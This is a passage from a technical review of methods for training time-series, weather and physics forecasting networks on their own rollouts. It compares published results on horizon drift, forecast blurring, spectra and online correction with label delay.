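| Series | Scheduled sampling, early | Scheduled sampling, late | Tagged, early | Tagged, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackey–Glass | 0.972 ± 0.006 | 0.887 ± 0.025 | 1.036 ± 0.017 | 0.870 ± 0.049 |
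| Weather | 1.002 ± 0.062 | 0.981 ± 0.110 | 1.580 ± 0.541 | 0.999 ± 0.312 |
| ETTh1 | 1.040 ± 0.006 | 1.059 ± 0.013 | 0.861 ± 0.080 | 0.957 ± 0.130 |

On Mackey–Glass, the benefit of ordinary scheduled sampling grows with lead time, as expected if the method reduces horizon drift. The benefit is still modest, since multiplying MSE by 0.887 lowers RMSE by about 6%. On Weather, the 2% change late in the forecast is much smaller than the spread. On ETTh1, scheduled sampling raised the error by 4% to 7% in all parts of the forecast.

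The tags turned the loss on ETTh1 into a 14% gain for early steps, but the average gain at late steps was smaller than the spread. On Weather, the tags made early steps much worse on average, and results varied widely between seeds. The theoretical case for tags is sound, but this experiment gives little reason to use them yet.

Green and colleagues also tested the networks on one another's generated inputs. Late in the forecast, all three networks often had lower one-step errors on the windows generated by the tagged network. Green and colleagues conclude that self-fed training can help by leading the rollout to easier inputs, as well as by improving predictions from a given input. These inputs may be easier simply because they are closer to the truth, which gives any network more information about the next true value.

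### A pneumatic valve and an industrial robot

Training on a model's own predictions gives the most consistent gains on data from machines. In *Comparison of neural network training strategies for the simulation of dynamical systems*, Strasser, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) trained five types of network both with measured outputs as inputs (series-parallel training) and with the networks' own predictions as inputs (parallel training). They tested every network in a long rollout. The numbers below are RMSEs divided by the standard deviation of the data.

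| Network | Valve, teacher forcing | Valve, free running | Robot, teacher forcing | Robot, free running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.94 | 0.69 |
| Simple recurrent | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.51 | 0.77 |
| LSTM | 0.82 | 0.32 | 1.95 | 0.68 |
| GRU | 1.53 | 0.28 | 1.76 | 0.67 |
| Convolutional | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.36 | 0.72 |

Free-running training gave lower errors than teacher forcing in all ten comparisons, by factors of 1.7 to 5.5. The valve networks trained on sequences of 500 steps and then ran for 3,500. On the robot, a linear model had an error of 0.82, which was lower than that of every teacher-forced network but higher than that of every free-running one. Strasser and colleagues' formula adds up the errors of all the outputs, so on the valve, which has two outputs, a constant forecast of the average would have an error of about 1.41, and the teacher-forced GRU did worse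 than that.

In these tests, unlike in most forecasting, the networks received the true control voltages or motor torques at every step, even though they no longer received the measured outputs. A utility would be in a similar position if it knew tomorrow's temperatures exactly. A network that has learned how the valve responds to voltage can recover from an error because it keeps receiving new, correct information.

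Strasser and colleagues attribute the result to a smaller mismatch between training and use. I expect the sampling rate also matters. They measured the valve 25,000 times a second, so its position hardly changes between measurements. A teacher-forced network can therefore score well by repeating the last value and learning little about the voltages, much as the speech network in the second explanation relied on the previous label. Measurement noise may also contribute, because it biases one-step training but has less effect on a model that never takes measurements as inputs after the start. They didn't vary any of these factors, and the table gives no spread over random seeds.

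### Short training runs and long chains of forecasts

Free running through hundreds of steps during training takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues found that short self-fed runs were enough for Seq-Flow, the model that revises its previous forecast whenever an observation arrives. On the simulated intensity of a particle beam, they trained it on at most four revisions in a row, and it stayed accurate over more than 400. When they trained it with true futures in place of its own earlier forecasts, errors built up quickly.

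The result shows that four rounds of self-fed training can stabilize a much longer chain of revisions when each revision uses a new observation. It is not evidence about ordinary rollouts, because the new observations limit how far an old mistake can carry, and no forecast in the beam test reached more than ten steps ahead.

One comparison in the same paper bears more directly on horizon drift. Huang and colleagues trained three versions of a diffusion model, which generates possible futures by gradually removing random noise. Two versions fed each predicted step back in as input, one after training on true inputs and the other after self-fed training. The third generated the whole forecast at once. For the three physical tasks, the score below measures error while accounting for the spread of the possible futures. For the random walk, it is the distance between the forecast distribution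 and the true one. Lower is better for both.

| Task | Rollout, true inputs in training | Rollout, self-fed training | Whole forecast at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle beam | 0.363 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| Burgers' equation | 0.0589 | 0.0143 | 0.0139 |
| Structure in a moving fluid | 0.0150 | 0.0031 | 0.0030 |
| Random walk | 1.270 | 2.765 | 2.260 |

On the physical tasks, self-fed training removed most of the rollout's error, but the direct forecast was still slightly better each time. On the random walk, which moves up or down by about 1 at each step, self-fed training more than doubled the error. We would expect this from Huszár's objection, because the model feeds back random draws.

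### Correcting the forecast afterwards

Another approach leaves the forecaster unchanged and trains a second network to correct its output. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting*, apply this to models that forecast in blocks. Their corrector takes a forecast block and the input window used to produce it, and estimates the error separately for the slow trend and the seasonal pattern. They report better accuracy with four forecasters on ten datasets. In one example, the forecaster took about ten minutes to train and the corrector took about one minute.

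The first evidence for a corrector is their finding that, for one model on ETTh1, the error was up to 28.8% higher with predicted inputs than with true ones. That figure overstates what any correction could recover, because the true inputs include measurements made after the forecast began, which no corrector has. They also found that block-wise rollouts matched or beat direct forecasts in 7 of 12 cases, so it can be worth correcting a rollout instead of switching to a direct forecast.

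In this method, the forecaster completes the whole rollout before the corrector changes anything. The corrected values never return to the input, so the method can remove a predictable part of the error but can't stop a mistake in one block from affecting the next. The forecaster trains on the first 70% of each series, while the corrector trains on the following 10%, which is closer to the test period. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting for test-period drift. Retraining the forecaster on the same extra data would show how much.

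In *AROpt*, Li, Cheng and Gu (2026) train the forecaster through its own block-wise rollouts. They give each block half the weight of the one before, and slightly less if its error is smaller than the previous block's. They report that networks trained for short horizons could then forecast more than 7.5 times as far, often more accurately than separate models trained for the long horizons. Because this compares a rollout with direct forecasts, it doesn't isolate the effect of self-fed training. That would require a comparison with a rollout of the same short-horizon network after ordinary training.

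### Conditions that go with a gain

The next table collects the comparisons between self-fed training and teacher forcing.

| Study | System | Noise | Length in training | Error after self-fed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teutsch and Mäder | Mackey–Glass, Thomas, Rössler | None | 121–182 steps | RMSE 8 to 24 times lower |
| Teutsch and Mäder | Lorenz, Lorenz'96 | None | 111 and 12 steps | RMSE 8 and 1.9 times higher |
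| Sangiorgio and colleagues | Four chaotic maps | 0.5–5% | 17–109 steps | MSE 36–46% lower, useful range barely longer |
| Sangiorgio and colleagues | Ozone | Real data | 48 steps | Late MSE about 25% lower |
| Vlachas and Koumoutsakos | Mackey–Glass | Two levels | Series of 1,120 steps | No clear change |
| Vlachas and Koumoutsakos | Darwin pressure | Real data | Series of 600 months | No gain |
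| Vlachas and Koumoutsakos | Cylinder flow | None | Series of 200 snapshots | Much lower if gradients pass through |
| Green and colleagues | Mackey–Glass | Random shocks | 20 steps | Late MSE 11% lower |
| Green and colleagues | Weather | Real data | 20 steps | No clear change |
| Green and colleagues | ETTh1 | Real data | 20 steps | Late MSE 6% higher |
| Strasser and colleagues | Valve, robot | Real data | 500 steps; 67 minutes of recordings | RMSE 1.7 to 5.5 times lower |
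| Huang and colleagues | Three physical tasks | Partly hidden state | 10-step forecasts | Score 4 to 7 times lower |
| Huang and colleagues | Random walk | Random steps | 5-step forecasts | Distance 2.2 times higher |

Three tests of self-fed training used the Mackey–Glass system, with results of a 24-fold gain, no clear change and an 11% gain. The system alone is therefore a poor guide to whether self-fed training will help. The forecasts covered 167, 896 and 20 steps respectively, the noise differed, and the 24-fold gain was relative to a network that had stopped training after 44 epochs.

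Training on a model's own predictions helps most reliably when the rollout is long but the system remains predictable, as with the regular vortices or the machines with known control inputs. Most of the error then comes from the model, and training can reduce it. When chaos or random shocks dominate, this training mainly pulls distant forecasts toward the average. That lowers the squared error, which may be all a utility needs, but it doesn't let the model predict precisely much further ahead.

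Several more specific patterns depend on a single study. Only Teutsch and Mäder tested the reverse schedule, which also did well with their LSTMs. The apparent benefit of tags comes from one of Green and colleagues' three series. The evidence on gradients conflicts. Vlachas and Koumoutsakos needed gradients for the cylinder flow, but Huang and colleagues stopped them and still got a stable model.

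A better experiment would use one simulated system in which the experimenter can separately adjust the amplification per step, the measurement noise and the number of hidden variables. It would train the same network with teacher forcing, with free running, and with free running but stopped gradients. It would also train a direct forecaster of similar size to measure how much a multi-step loss achieves without feedback. Every version would get the same number of updates, its own tuned learning rate and at least ten random seeds, with no early stopping.

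The experimenter could also run the test for exposure bias described under the second explanation. If self-fed training reduces exposure bias, the new error the model makes at each step from its own predictions should shrink even without noise or hidden variables. If self-fed training compensates for missing information, it should help only as noise or hidden variables are added, and it should help less when the model sees a longer history. The experimenter could measure the variance of the forecasts to check the remaining possibility, that the network has only learned to stay near the average.

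## Tests in weather forecasting and physical simulation

A weather model with a six-hour time step produces a ten-day forecast in 40 runs, 39 of which start from its own output. Weather forecasting therefore depends on rollouts more than most fields do, and its researchers have tried nearly all the training methods described so far on full-sized models. They disagree about how many steps of its own output a model should train on, and about whether the lower errors from this training mean better forecasts or only smoother ones.

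### Five ways to fine-tune one regional model

Cai and Lin started with their regional version of Aurora, already trained for 400 passes through the data to predict one step, and trained copies of it for 50 more passes using five different methods. The table shows the mean absolute error of near-surface temperature, in degrees, at the end of a seven-day forecast. Feature matching, the only method not covered earlier, penalizes predicted states that a second network can distinguish from real ones.

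| Training | Taiwan | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step only | 3.029 | 5.250 | 5.296 |
| Feature matching | 3.034 | 5.317 | 5.385 |
| Unrolling over two steps | 2.898 | 4.828 | 5.075 |
| Replay buffer | 2.728 | 4.566 | 4.729 |
| Added noise | 2.691 | 5.068 | 4.885 |
| Self-Output Fine-Tuning | 2.609 | 4.762 | 4.657 |

In Cai and Lin's main results, their own method, Self-Output Fine-Tuning, had the lowest error on all four variables around Taiwan. The replay buffer beat it on all four in Europe and on one in North America. Self-Output Fine-Tuning therefore did better in seven of the 12 comparisons between the two methods, which is not enough to rank them clearly.

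Added noise did surprisingly well around Taiwan, achieving 80% of Self-Output Fine-Tuning's improvement in temperature forecasts even though random numbers don't resemble the model's own mistakes. Much of the gain there may therefore come from the model amplifying errors less, whatever their form. In Europe, noise achieved only 37% of the improvement, and it made temperature forecasts for about 1.5 km up less accurate than those from one-step training.

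Cai and Lin say the methods used the same computational budget. But their two-step unrolling, with a step they describe as one hour, trained the model on only two hours of a 168-hour forecast. The comparison shows that very short unrolling is a poor use of that budget, but it is weak evidence about the multi-day unrolling that other weather models use. The one-step model also got no extra passes. Feature matching is a rough control for this, since it had the extra passes and did not improve. They report no spread over random seeds, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

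Another question is whether the regional model has the information it needs. The European region is about 3,000 km wide. A weather system moving east at 40 km/h crosses it in about three days, so much of the weather over Europe on day seven was outside the region when the forecast began. Regional physics-based models usually take the weather at their edges from a global forecast, but Cai and Lin describe no such input. Near the western edge, even the best one-step model could then only predict an average over the weather that might arrive. This is the missing information of the third explanation, and in the noisy series used there, training on a frozen copy's predictions improved long forecasts although no input was unfamiliar. Supplying the true weather in a frame around the region would show how much of the gain remains once the model can see what is coming. (The longitudes printed for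 North America, 115°E to 159.75°E, are those of Japan and eastern Siberia, so it isn't certain which weather those results describe.)

Cai and Lin also tried their method on a version of Pangu-Weather that they trained from scratch. The temperature error at seven days fell from 29.4 to 27.9 degrees. The model had evidently failed to produce usable forecasts with or without the method, so this result is little evidence of whether the method improves forecasting.

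### How long should the training rollout be?

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) made long training rollouts popular with *GraphCast*. During training, they raised the number of steps in the loss from 1 (six hours) to 12 (three days). They found that more steps improved the later part of the forecast but made it blurrier.

Many newer models follow a similar schedule. *Learning to Advect* (2026) trains on one-step forecasts for 260,000 updates, then on rollouts of 2, 4, 6 and up to 12 six-hour steps, backpropagating through every step. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) goes up to 20 steps, with 500 updates at each length. Aurora also has a rollout stage, where it trains only small additions to the attention layers, according to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), which keeps memory use manageable for a model with 1.3 billion weights.

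A forecaster can also cover the same time with fewer, longer steps. The model in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) advances 24 hours at a time and trains on three steps, because longer rollouts did not improve its scores. The German weather service instead uses a model with a three-hour step and no training rollout, described in *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). That model has been in full operational use since March 2026.

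The most informative test of rollout length is in *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model built by the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. The team lengthened the training rollout one six-hour step at a time, from two steps to twelve, and measured the error at several lead times after each stage. Errors several days ahead fell until the rollout reached about seven steps (42 hours), then levelled off or rose. The error at six hours rose slightly for most of the process, and the error at 24 hours also rose once the rollout was longer than about six steps.

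*Searth Transformer* (2026) compares much longer rollouts of 20, 40 and 60 steps, which cover 5, 10 and 15 days, using its own variant of rollout training. Error grew more slowly with each increase in length, but forecasts at short lead times became slightly worse.

| Source | Time step | Steps in training | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göcke and colleagues | 3 hours | 1 | 3 hours |
| Daub and colleagues | 6 hours | 7, after trying up to 12 | 42 hours |
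| Lam and colleagues | 6 hours | 1 rising to 12 | 3 days |
| *Learning to Advect* | 6 hours | 2 rising to 12 | 3 days |
| *AIFS-SUBS* | 24 hours | 3 | 3 days |
| *Searth Transformer* | 6 hours | 20, 40 or 60 | 5, 10 or 15 days |

The number of steps is a poor basis for comparing training rollouts, since three long steps and twelve short ones can cover the same three days. No single rollout length is best for every purpose. The same weights produce every step of the forecast, so training that favours accuracy at day ten reduces it at hour six, and the right balance depends on which forecasts people use.

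The turning point at seven steps may also be partly due to the training schedule. In the FastNet experiment, each additional step came with another pass through the data, so rollout length and training time rose together. Daub and colleagues suspect that something went wrong with the training in the longest runs. A version of the model with a finer grid was still improving when they stopped training it at seven steps. Training time is another reason to stop early. For the coarser model, training on the full series of rollouts took 76 hours, compared with 54 hours for all the one-step training before it.

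### Why the lowest error can belong to a blurred forecast

Suppose a storm with winds of 20 metres per second will hit either town A or town B tomorrow, with equal probability, and the other town will be calm. The table shows the sum of the squared errors at the two towns.

| Forecast | Error if the storm hits A | Error if it hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at A, calm at B | 0 | 800 | 400 |
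| Calm at both | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 at both | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability. If a forecast puts the storm at A and it hits B, the forecast is wrong at both towns. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Because of it, forecasting a storm at A scores no better on average than forecasting no storm at all. Forecasting a moderate wind at both towns halves the expected squared error, although that outcome is impossible and no one would issue a storm warning for it.

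Absolute error, which Cai and Lin use, has the same problem. If the storm is equally likely to hit any one of three towns, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is calm weather at all three.

One-step training does little to reward the network for spreading storms out, because a storm's position six hours ahead is nearly certain. Three days ahead, many positions are possible, so a training loss that includes the third day rewards spreading. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can't limit the spreading to the third day. This may be why long training rollouts also make the first few hours of the forecast worse.

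Averaging over positions removes small features first. Suppose a wave pattern could be in either of two positions 200 km apart. If its wavelength is 2,000 km, the two versions nearly coincide, and their average keeps 90% of the wave's energy. At a wavelength of 1,000 km, it keeps 65%. At 400 km, the crests of one version fall on the troughs of the other, and the wave disappears. Researchers can therefore detect blurring with a power spectrum, which shows how much of a field's variation occurs at each wavelength.

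### Evidence from spectra

Daub and colleagues compared the spectra of their forecasts with those of real weather, for features between 200 and 2,000 km across. Each step they added to the training rollout increased the mismatch. Up to about seven steps, the blurrier forecasts also had lower errors several days ahead. Beyond that, the spectra kept getting worse without any benefit.

The German model's developers ran a smaller trial before deciding against rollouts. They fine-tuned a version with a 52 km grid on eight three-hour steps. In June 2025, its errors were lower than those of ICON, the weather service's physics-based model, for most variables above the surface in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. But the fine-tuning had removed detail at scales below 1,000 km. Göcke and colleagues chose to keep the detail rather than the lower error because they wanted to use training data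 with a 13 km grid.

The final model still smooths its forecasts somewhat, even though it was trained without a rollout. It has less small-scale variation than ICON, and it underestimated the strength of Typhoon Sinlaku in April 2026. Squared error rewards some smoothing even over a single three-hour step. In the model's pressure field, by contrast, small-scale noise grows with lead time. Göcke and colleagues suspect that this noise contributes to the model's pressure forecasts being less accurate than ICON's after about two days. After three days, the model also produces far too much rain at isolated grid points along coasts. Training on rollouts might suppress such noise, but similar rain spots in early versions of the European weather centre's AIFS disappeared when its developers gave soil moisture less weight in training.

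Most of GraphCast's advantage over a physics-based model does not come from blurring. Lam and colleagues compared it with HRES, the European centre's most accurate single forecast, and GraphCast had the lower error for 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. They then fitted a filter to each model's forecasts that blurred them by whatever amount minimized the error. GraphCast still had the lower error for 88.0% of the combinations.

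That test compares two models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain from rollout training comes from smoothing. A researcher could find out by applying the same kind of filter to a model before and after rollout training. If the filtered one-step model does as well as the rollout-trained one, the model has learned little from the extra training beyond when to smooth its forecasts.

Cai and Lin did not compare spectra, but their results indirectly test whether Self-Output Fine-Tuning only smoothed the forecasts. Around Taiwan, the method lowered the Fréchet distance between predicted and real states at seven days from 1.105 to 0.737. Smoothing alone should have raised this distance, if Aurora's encoder responds to smoothness. Training on a single generated step also encourages blurring less than training on several days does.

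### Training on more than one possible forecast

*On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) similarly describes a trade-off in which rollout fine-tuning lowers the error at long lead times but makes the forecasts resemble the average of many possible ones. As an alternative, it tests an adjusted squared error that scores the strength of each wavelength separately from its position, so that weakening features whose position the network can't predict reduces the error less.

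Another way out is to let the model produce several forecasts and score them together. The model in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) receives random numbers as an extra input and makes two forecasts from the same starting state. Its loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for two forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an outcome $y$ is, in its unbiased form,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y|\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2|.$$

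Lower scores are better, and the last term lowers the score when the two forecasts differ. In the example with two towns, two forecasts that both predict a wind of 10 everywhere have an expected score of 20, as do two that always put the storm at A. If each forecast instead puts a full-strength storm at A or B at random, the expected score is 10, so the realistic forecasts now score better than the other two pairs.

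This loss also avoids most of Huszár's objection to feeding random draws back into training. The objection applies when each draw is scored separately against the recorded sequence, because the network then learns to ignore its input. CRPS scores the draws as a group. If the network has the right probabilities for each step, the draws have the right spread several steps later, and no other network can get a better expected score. The model in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* can therefore train on long rollouts without the loss favoring blurred forecasts. It passes gradients only through the last step, so memory use doesn't grow with rollout length.

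CRPS also has a weakness, because training adds it up location by location. Two forecasts in which a separate coin toss decided whether each town had a storm would score just as well as the realistic pair, even though half of such forecasts would contain two storms or none.

### Simulated flows and waves

Physical simulators let researchers test the same methods on systems with known equations. *HERO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with two baselines, PDE-Refiner (Lippe and colleagues, 2023) and a five-step version of Brandstetter and colleagues' pushforward trick.

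PDE-Refiner attributes compounding error to the squared-error loss, which gives almost no weight to components of a field with small amplitudes, often the small-scale ones. If a ripple is a thousandth as strong as the main wave, missing it adds only a millionth as much to the loss as missing the main wave would. A network trained on this loss can therefore miss ripples that may be perfectly predictable, unlike in blurring, where small features are lost because they are unpredictable. In a nonlinear system, ripples interact with larger waves, so a network that misses the ripples eventually gets the larger waves wrong too. To correct this, PDE-Refiner makes a first prediction and then repeatedly adds a little noise and removes it again, with less noise each time, so that the network has to learn weaker and weaker components.

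The next table gives errors after 100 steps for one type of network, relative to the size of the true field. A forecast of zero everywhere would have an error of 1.

| System | One-step | Pushforward | PDE-Refiner | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | 0.541 | 0.236 | 0.495 | 0.153 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 1.131 | 0.972 | 1.064 | 0.640 |
| Anisotropic diffusion | 1.868 | 1.355 | 0.786 | 0.521 |
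| Decaying turbulence | 13.629 | 6.271 | 9.888 | 4.101 |

The two older methods, the pushforward trick and PDE-Refiner, both beat one-step training on all four systems, but neither is reliably better than the other. In Zhang and colleagues' main results, which cover six systems, PDE-Refiner beat the pushforward trick on one system with this network and on five with another network.

It is less clear that the pushforward trick slowed the growth of error. On Burgers' equation, it lowered error by 58% after one step and by 56% after 100 steps, so error grew about 13-fold with or without it. Each network had only 50 short simulations to learn from, so the generated inputs may have helped mainly as extra training data. In decaying turbulence, however, error growth fell from about 300-fold to 180-fold with the trick.

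Unrolling may help because the network sees its own predictions during training or because gradients pass through several steps. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* separates the two effects by comparing one-step training, unrolling with stopped gradients and full unrolling. Full unrolling was the most accurate, but unrolling with stopped gradients came close, so most of the benefit in those simulators came from training on the network's own predictions. Using the network to correct a conventional numerical solver, instead of replacing it, could help more than the gradients did.

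### HERO's comparison with past failures

HERO adds a comparison with the network's own failures to ordinary rollout training. During training, it produces extra rollouts from an older copy of the network and from a slightly disturbed input, and picks the worst rollout as a reference. With $d$ as the current rollout's error and $d_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference's, it adds to the loss

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta(d - d_{\text{ref}} + m)}\big),$$

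which is large when the current rollout has not beaten the reference by the margin $m$. On the six main systems, HERO's error after 100 steps was 34% to 37% lower than that of the best competing method. The gain is remarkably uniform for systems that range from diffusion to chaos.

The mechanism Zhang and colleagues propose does not easily explain a gain of this size. They show that the added term only gives some examples more weight in training. With their settings, $\lambda$ is at most 0.02, so no example's weight can rise by more than 2%.

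In one of HERO's control experiments, the reference is always a copy of the current rollout, so $d = d_{\text{ref}}$ and every example gets the same extra weight of about 1%. That should change almost nothing, yet the error in decaying turbulence fell by 8%. This may be because the added term passes gradients through all five steps, whereas the pushforward baseline stops them, or because the results vary that much between runs. HERO also needs more computation per update than the baselines because it computes additional rollouts.

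Even the improved forecasts have limited use at the longest lead times. HERO's error of 4.1 in decaying turbulence is more than four times that of predicting no flow, partly because the score divides the error by the size of the true flow, which weakens over time. HERO's error stayed below 10% for an average of 26.5 steps, compared with 22.3 for the pushforward trick and 17.6 for one-step training.

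### The same error from different faults

If the true signal is a regular wave, the three forecasts below all have a squared error equal to the variance of the wave.

| Forecast | Energy relative to the true wave | Correlation with the true wave |
|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 0 | None |
| Right size, a sixth of a cycle late | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right timing, twice the size | 4 | 1 |

When a forecast wave is more than a sixth of a cycle out of step, it has a larger squared error than a flat line, even if its shape is perfect. Timing errors therefore push a network trained on squared error to flatten its output, just as uncertain storm positions do.

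*Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes* (Samanta and Behera, 2026) examines the source of error in forecasts of simulated flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices at regular intervals. One network compressed each snapshot of the flow to a few numbers, and an LSTM trained with teacher forcing predicted those numbers one step ahead. In rollouts of about 535 steps, or 30 cycles, between 97% and 98% of the error was in the timing, because the predicted cycle was slightly too fast or too slow. The size of the oscillation was within 0.15% of the true value.

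This fits the error recursion with an amplification of 1. On a stable cycle, errors in size shrink, but errors in timing persist. If the network falls slightly further behind at each step, the total delay grows linearly, even without chaos or unfamiliar inputs.

The drift totaled 0.02 to 0.03 radians over the whole rollout, which makes the final error 2% to 3% of the wave's size. Per step, it was roughly a twentieth of the network's typical one-step error, so a one-step test could hardly detect it. Samanta and Behera trained 40 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All reached nearly the same one-step error, but the factor by which error grew during the rollout averaged 5.7, with a standard deviation of 4.0. This factor did not measurably correlate with the one-step error. Adding noise to the training inputs did not remove the drift at any level they tried.

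Because the timing error grows steadily, it can be corrected without retraining. The method measures the drift over the first 150 steps, where the true values are assumed to be available, and shifts the rest of the forecast to compensate. This removed 41% to 71% of the remaining error in the compressed variables, averaged over repeated training runs. Error in the full flow fields fell by only 8% to 15% in single runs, because most of it came from the compression. For a perfectly regular flow, repeating the last observed cycle worked about as well as the corrected network. When the incoming flow varied slowly, repetition failed badly, but the correction still removed about half of the error. The method needs a clear rhythm, and it failed for a more irregular wake.

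In Esmail and colleagues' forecasts of earthquake recordings, timing errors were large enough to ruin a forecast. When the network predicted one block of the signal at a time, the median timing error grew from 0.14 radians in the first 20 seconds to 0.58 in the last. In 21% of these forecasts, part of the later signal matched the true signal better when turned upside down. Training the network to predict four blocks at once lowered that share to 9.5%.

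Esmail and colleagues scored timing and spectrum separately, and the two did not improve together. Predicting four blocks raised the median correlation with the true signal from 0.886 to 0.954 but barely changed the error in the spectrum. Adding loss terms, including one that compares spectra, then reduced the spectral error by 12% while the correlation fell to 0.949. A spectrum contains no information about timing, so turning a wave upside down leaves its spectrum unchanged. For the same reason, the weather models' spectra can show that a storm is blurred but not that a sharp storm is in the wrong place.

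Feedback did not cause all of the failures. An earthquake's fast P waves arrive before its stronger S waves, and forecasts were reliable when the observed part of the recording included both. Accuracy dropped sharply when the observed part ended before the S waves arrived, probably because the early signal did not determine what would follow.

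## Retraining during the test period

The training methods in the last three sections are applied before the forecaster goes into use. After that, the weights stay fixed, while the system being forecast may keep changing. Updating the model from new observations is the obvious remedy for test-period drift, the loss of accuracy at a fixed lead time. It could also affect horizon drift, since an outdated model adds more error at some lead times than at others.

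### An outdated model at different lead times

Suppose each value of a series used to be 0.9 times the previous value plus noise, and the coefficient has since risen to 0.95. The series has variance 1 before and after the change. A frozen one-step model still multiplies by 0.9, so its rollout forecast at lead time $h$ is $0.9^h$ times the last observation. The best forecast is now $0.95^h$ times that observation, so the outdated coefficient adds $(0.95^h - 0.9^h)^2$ to the mean squared error.

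| Lead time | Unavoidable error | Added by the old coefficient | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.0025 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.401 | 0.034 | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0.642 | 0.063 | 9.7% |
| 24 | 0.915 | 0.045 | 4.9% |

A utility that checked only its next-hour forecasts could easily miss this. Refitting the coefficient removes all the added error, so in this case retraining slows the growth of error over the first ten steps.

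Feedback does not cause this loss, however, because separate direct models fitted to the old data would have learned the coefficients $0.9^h$ and lost just as much accuracy. Retraining also does not remove causes of error growth that were present from the start. In the noisy series of the third explanation, a one-step model refitted on fresh data gets the multiplier 0.72 again, and its five-step rollout still has 10% extra error.

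### From full retraining to small correctors

The most thorough update is to retrain the whole model from scratch on all the data up to the present. Fine-tuning, or warm-start retraining, takes less compute because it continues from the current weights and uses only recent observations. If those observations cover only part of the year, the fine-tuned network can lose accuracy on seasons it has not seen lately.

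An adapter is a small trainable module around a frozen network. Some adapters change the network's input, some change its output, and some do both. In *The Forecast After the Forecast*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) limit how much an adapter can change. With $F(X)$ as the frozen forecast, the corrected forecast is

$$\tilde{Y} = F(X) + \delta\, A(F(X), X),$$

where every entry of the adapter's output $A$ lies between −1 and 1, so no forecast value can move by more than $\delta$. They train the adapter on past data and needn't update it during the test period.

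A correction can point in the right direction and still be too large. If $r$ is the frozen model's error and $g$ the proposed correction, the squared error is lowest when the forecaster applies the fraction

$$\delta^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r \cdot g]}{\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2]}.$$

Suppose the adapter proposes adding 2 at each of three steps, and the errors turn out to be 1, 2 and 0. The best fraction of the correction to apply is 6/12, or one half, which lowers the sum of squared errors from 5 to 2. Applying the full correction leaves the sum at 5.

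Most adapters for the test period learn by gradient steps as outcomes arrive. A closed-form corrector instead computes its new weights directly with a formula. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, use recursive least squares (RLS), a standard method from signal processing. For each variable and lead time, their corrector computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of four numbers: the frozen forecast, a constant 1, the latest observation, and the value one season earlier. (They subtract the average of the last day from the latter two.) The weights start at 1, 0, 0 and 0, so at first the output is just the frozen forecast. When the true value $y$ becomes available, the update is

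$$k = \frac{Px}{\lambda + x^\top P x}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + k\,(y - w^\top x), \qquad P \leftarrow \frac{1}{\lambda}\big(P - k\,x^\top P\big).$$

The bracket $y - w^\top x$ is the error of the corrected forecast, and $k$ sets how far each weight moves in response. The matrix $P$ measures the remaining uncertainty in the weights, so weights that the data have barely constrained move further. The forgetting factor $\lambda$, at most 1, reduces the influence of old examples.

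If the corrector learns only a constant offset, then $x = 1$ and $y$ is the frozen model's error. With $\lambda = 1$ and a large initial $P$, the step size $k$ is close to 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, so the offset is the plain average of all errors so far. With $\lambda = 0.99$, $k$ settles at 0.01, and the offset in effect depends on about the last 100 examples, or four days of hourly data. With $\lambda = 0.9999$, it depends on about the last 10,000, or more than a year.

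*Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) pairs a frozen foundation model with a second forecaster, a linear model fitted to recent data and updated at regular intervals. The method, now called ELF, combines the two forecasts, giving more weight to whichever model has been more accurate.

### Waiting for the outcome

All these updates require true values, which arrive late when the forecast is long. The timeline below follows an hourly forecast issued at hour 0 for hours 1 to 24.

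| Hour | True values known | Possible update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 24 | None |
| 1 | 1 of 24 | Only from the error at hour 1 |
| 12 | 12 of 24 | Only from the errors at hours 1 to 12 |
| 24 | 24 of 24 | From the whole forecast |
| 48 | 24 of 24 | From the whole forecast, if meter readings take a day to process |

The label delay is the time between issuing a forecast and being able to train on its outcome. It is easy to ignore in a historical test because the whole series is already available. For example, a model might forecast hours 1 to 24, then train on all 24 outcomes at hour 1. Its next forecast covers hours 2 to 25, and it has just trained on the correct values for 23 of those 24 hours.

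Fentazi and colleagues measured the effect of this leak by testing correctors with both kinds of timing. The table shows MSEs on data scaled to have variance 1 in the training period. DLinear is a linear forecaster, and PatchTST is a Transformer that reads the series in patches. ETTh2 contains hourly measurements from electricity transformers, and ETTm1 contains 15-minute measurements.

| Data and forecaster | Corrector | Frozen model | Leaky timing | Honest timing |
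|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, DLinear | Average of recent errors | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| ETTh2, PatchTST | Average of recent errors | 6.80 | 0.63 | 1.32 |
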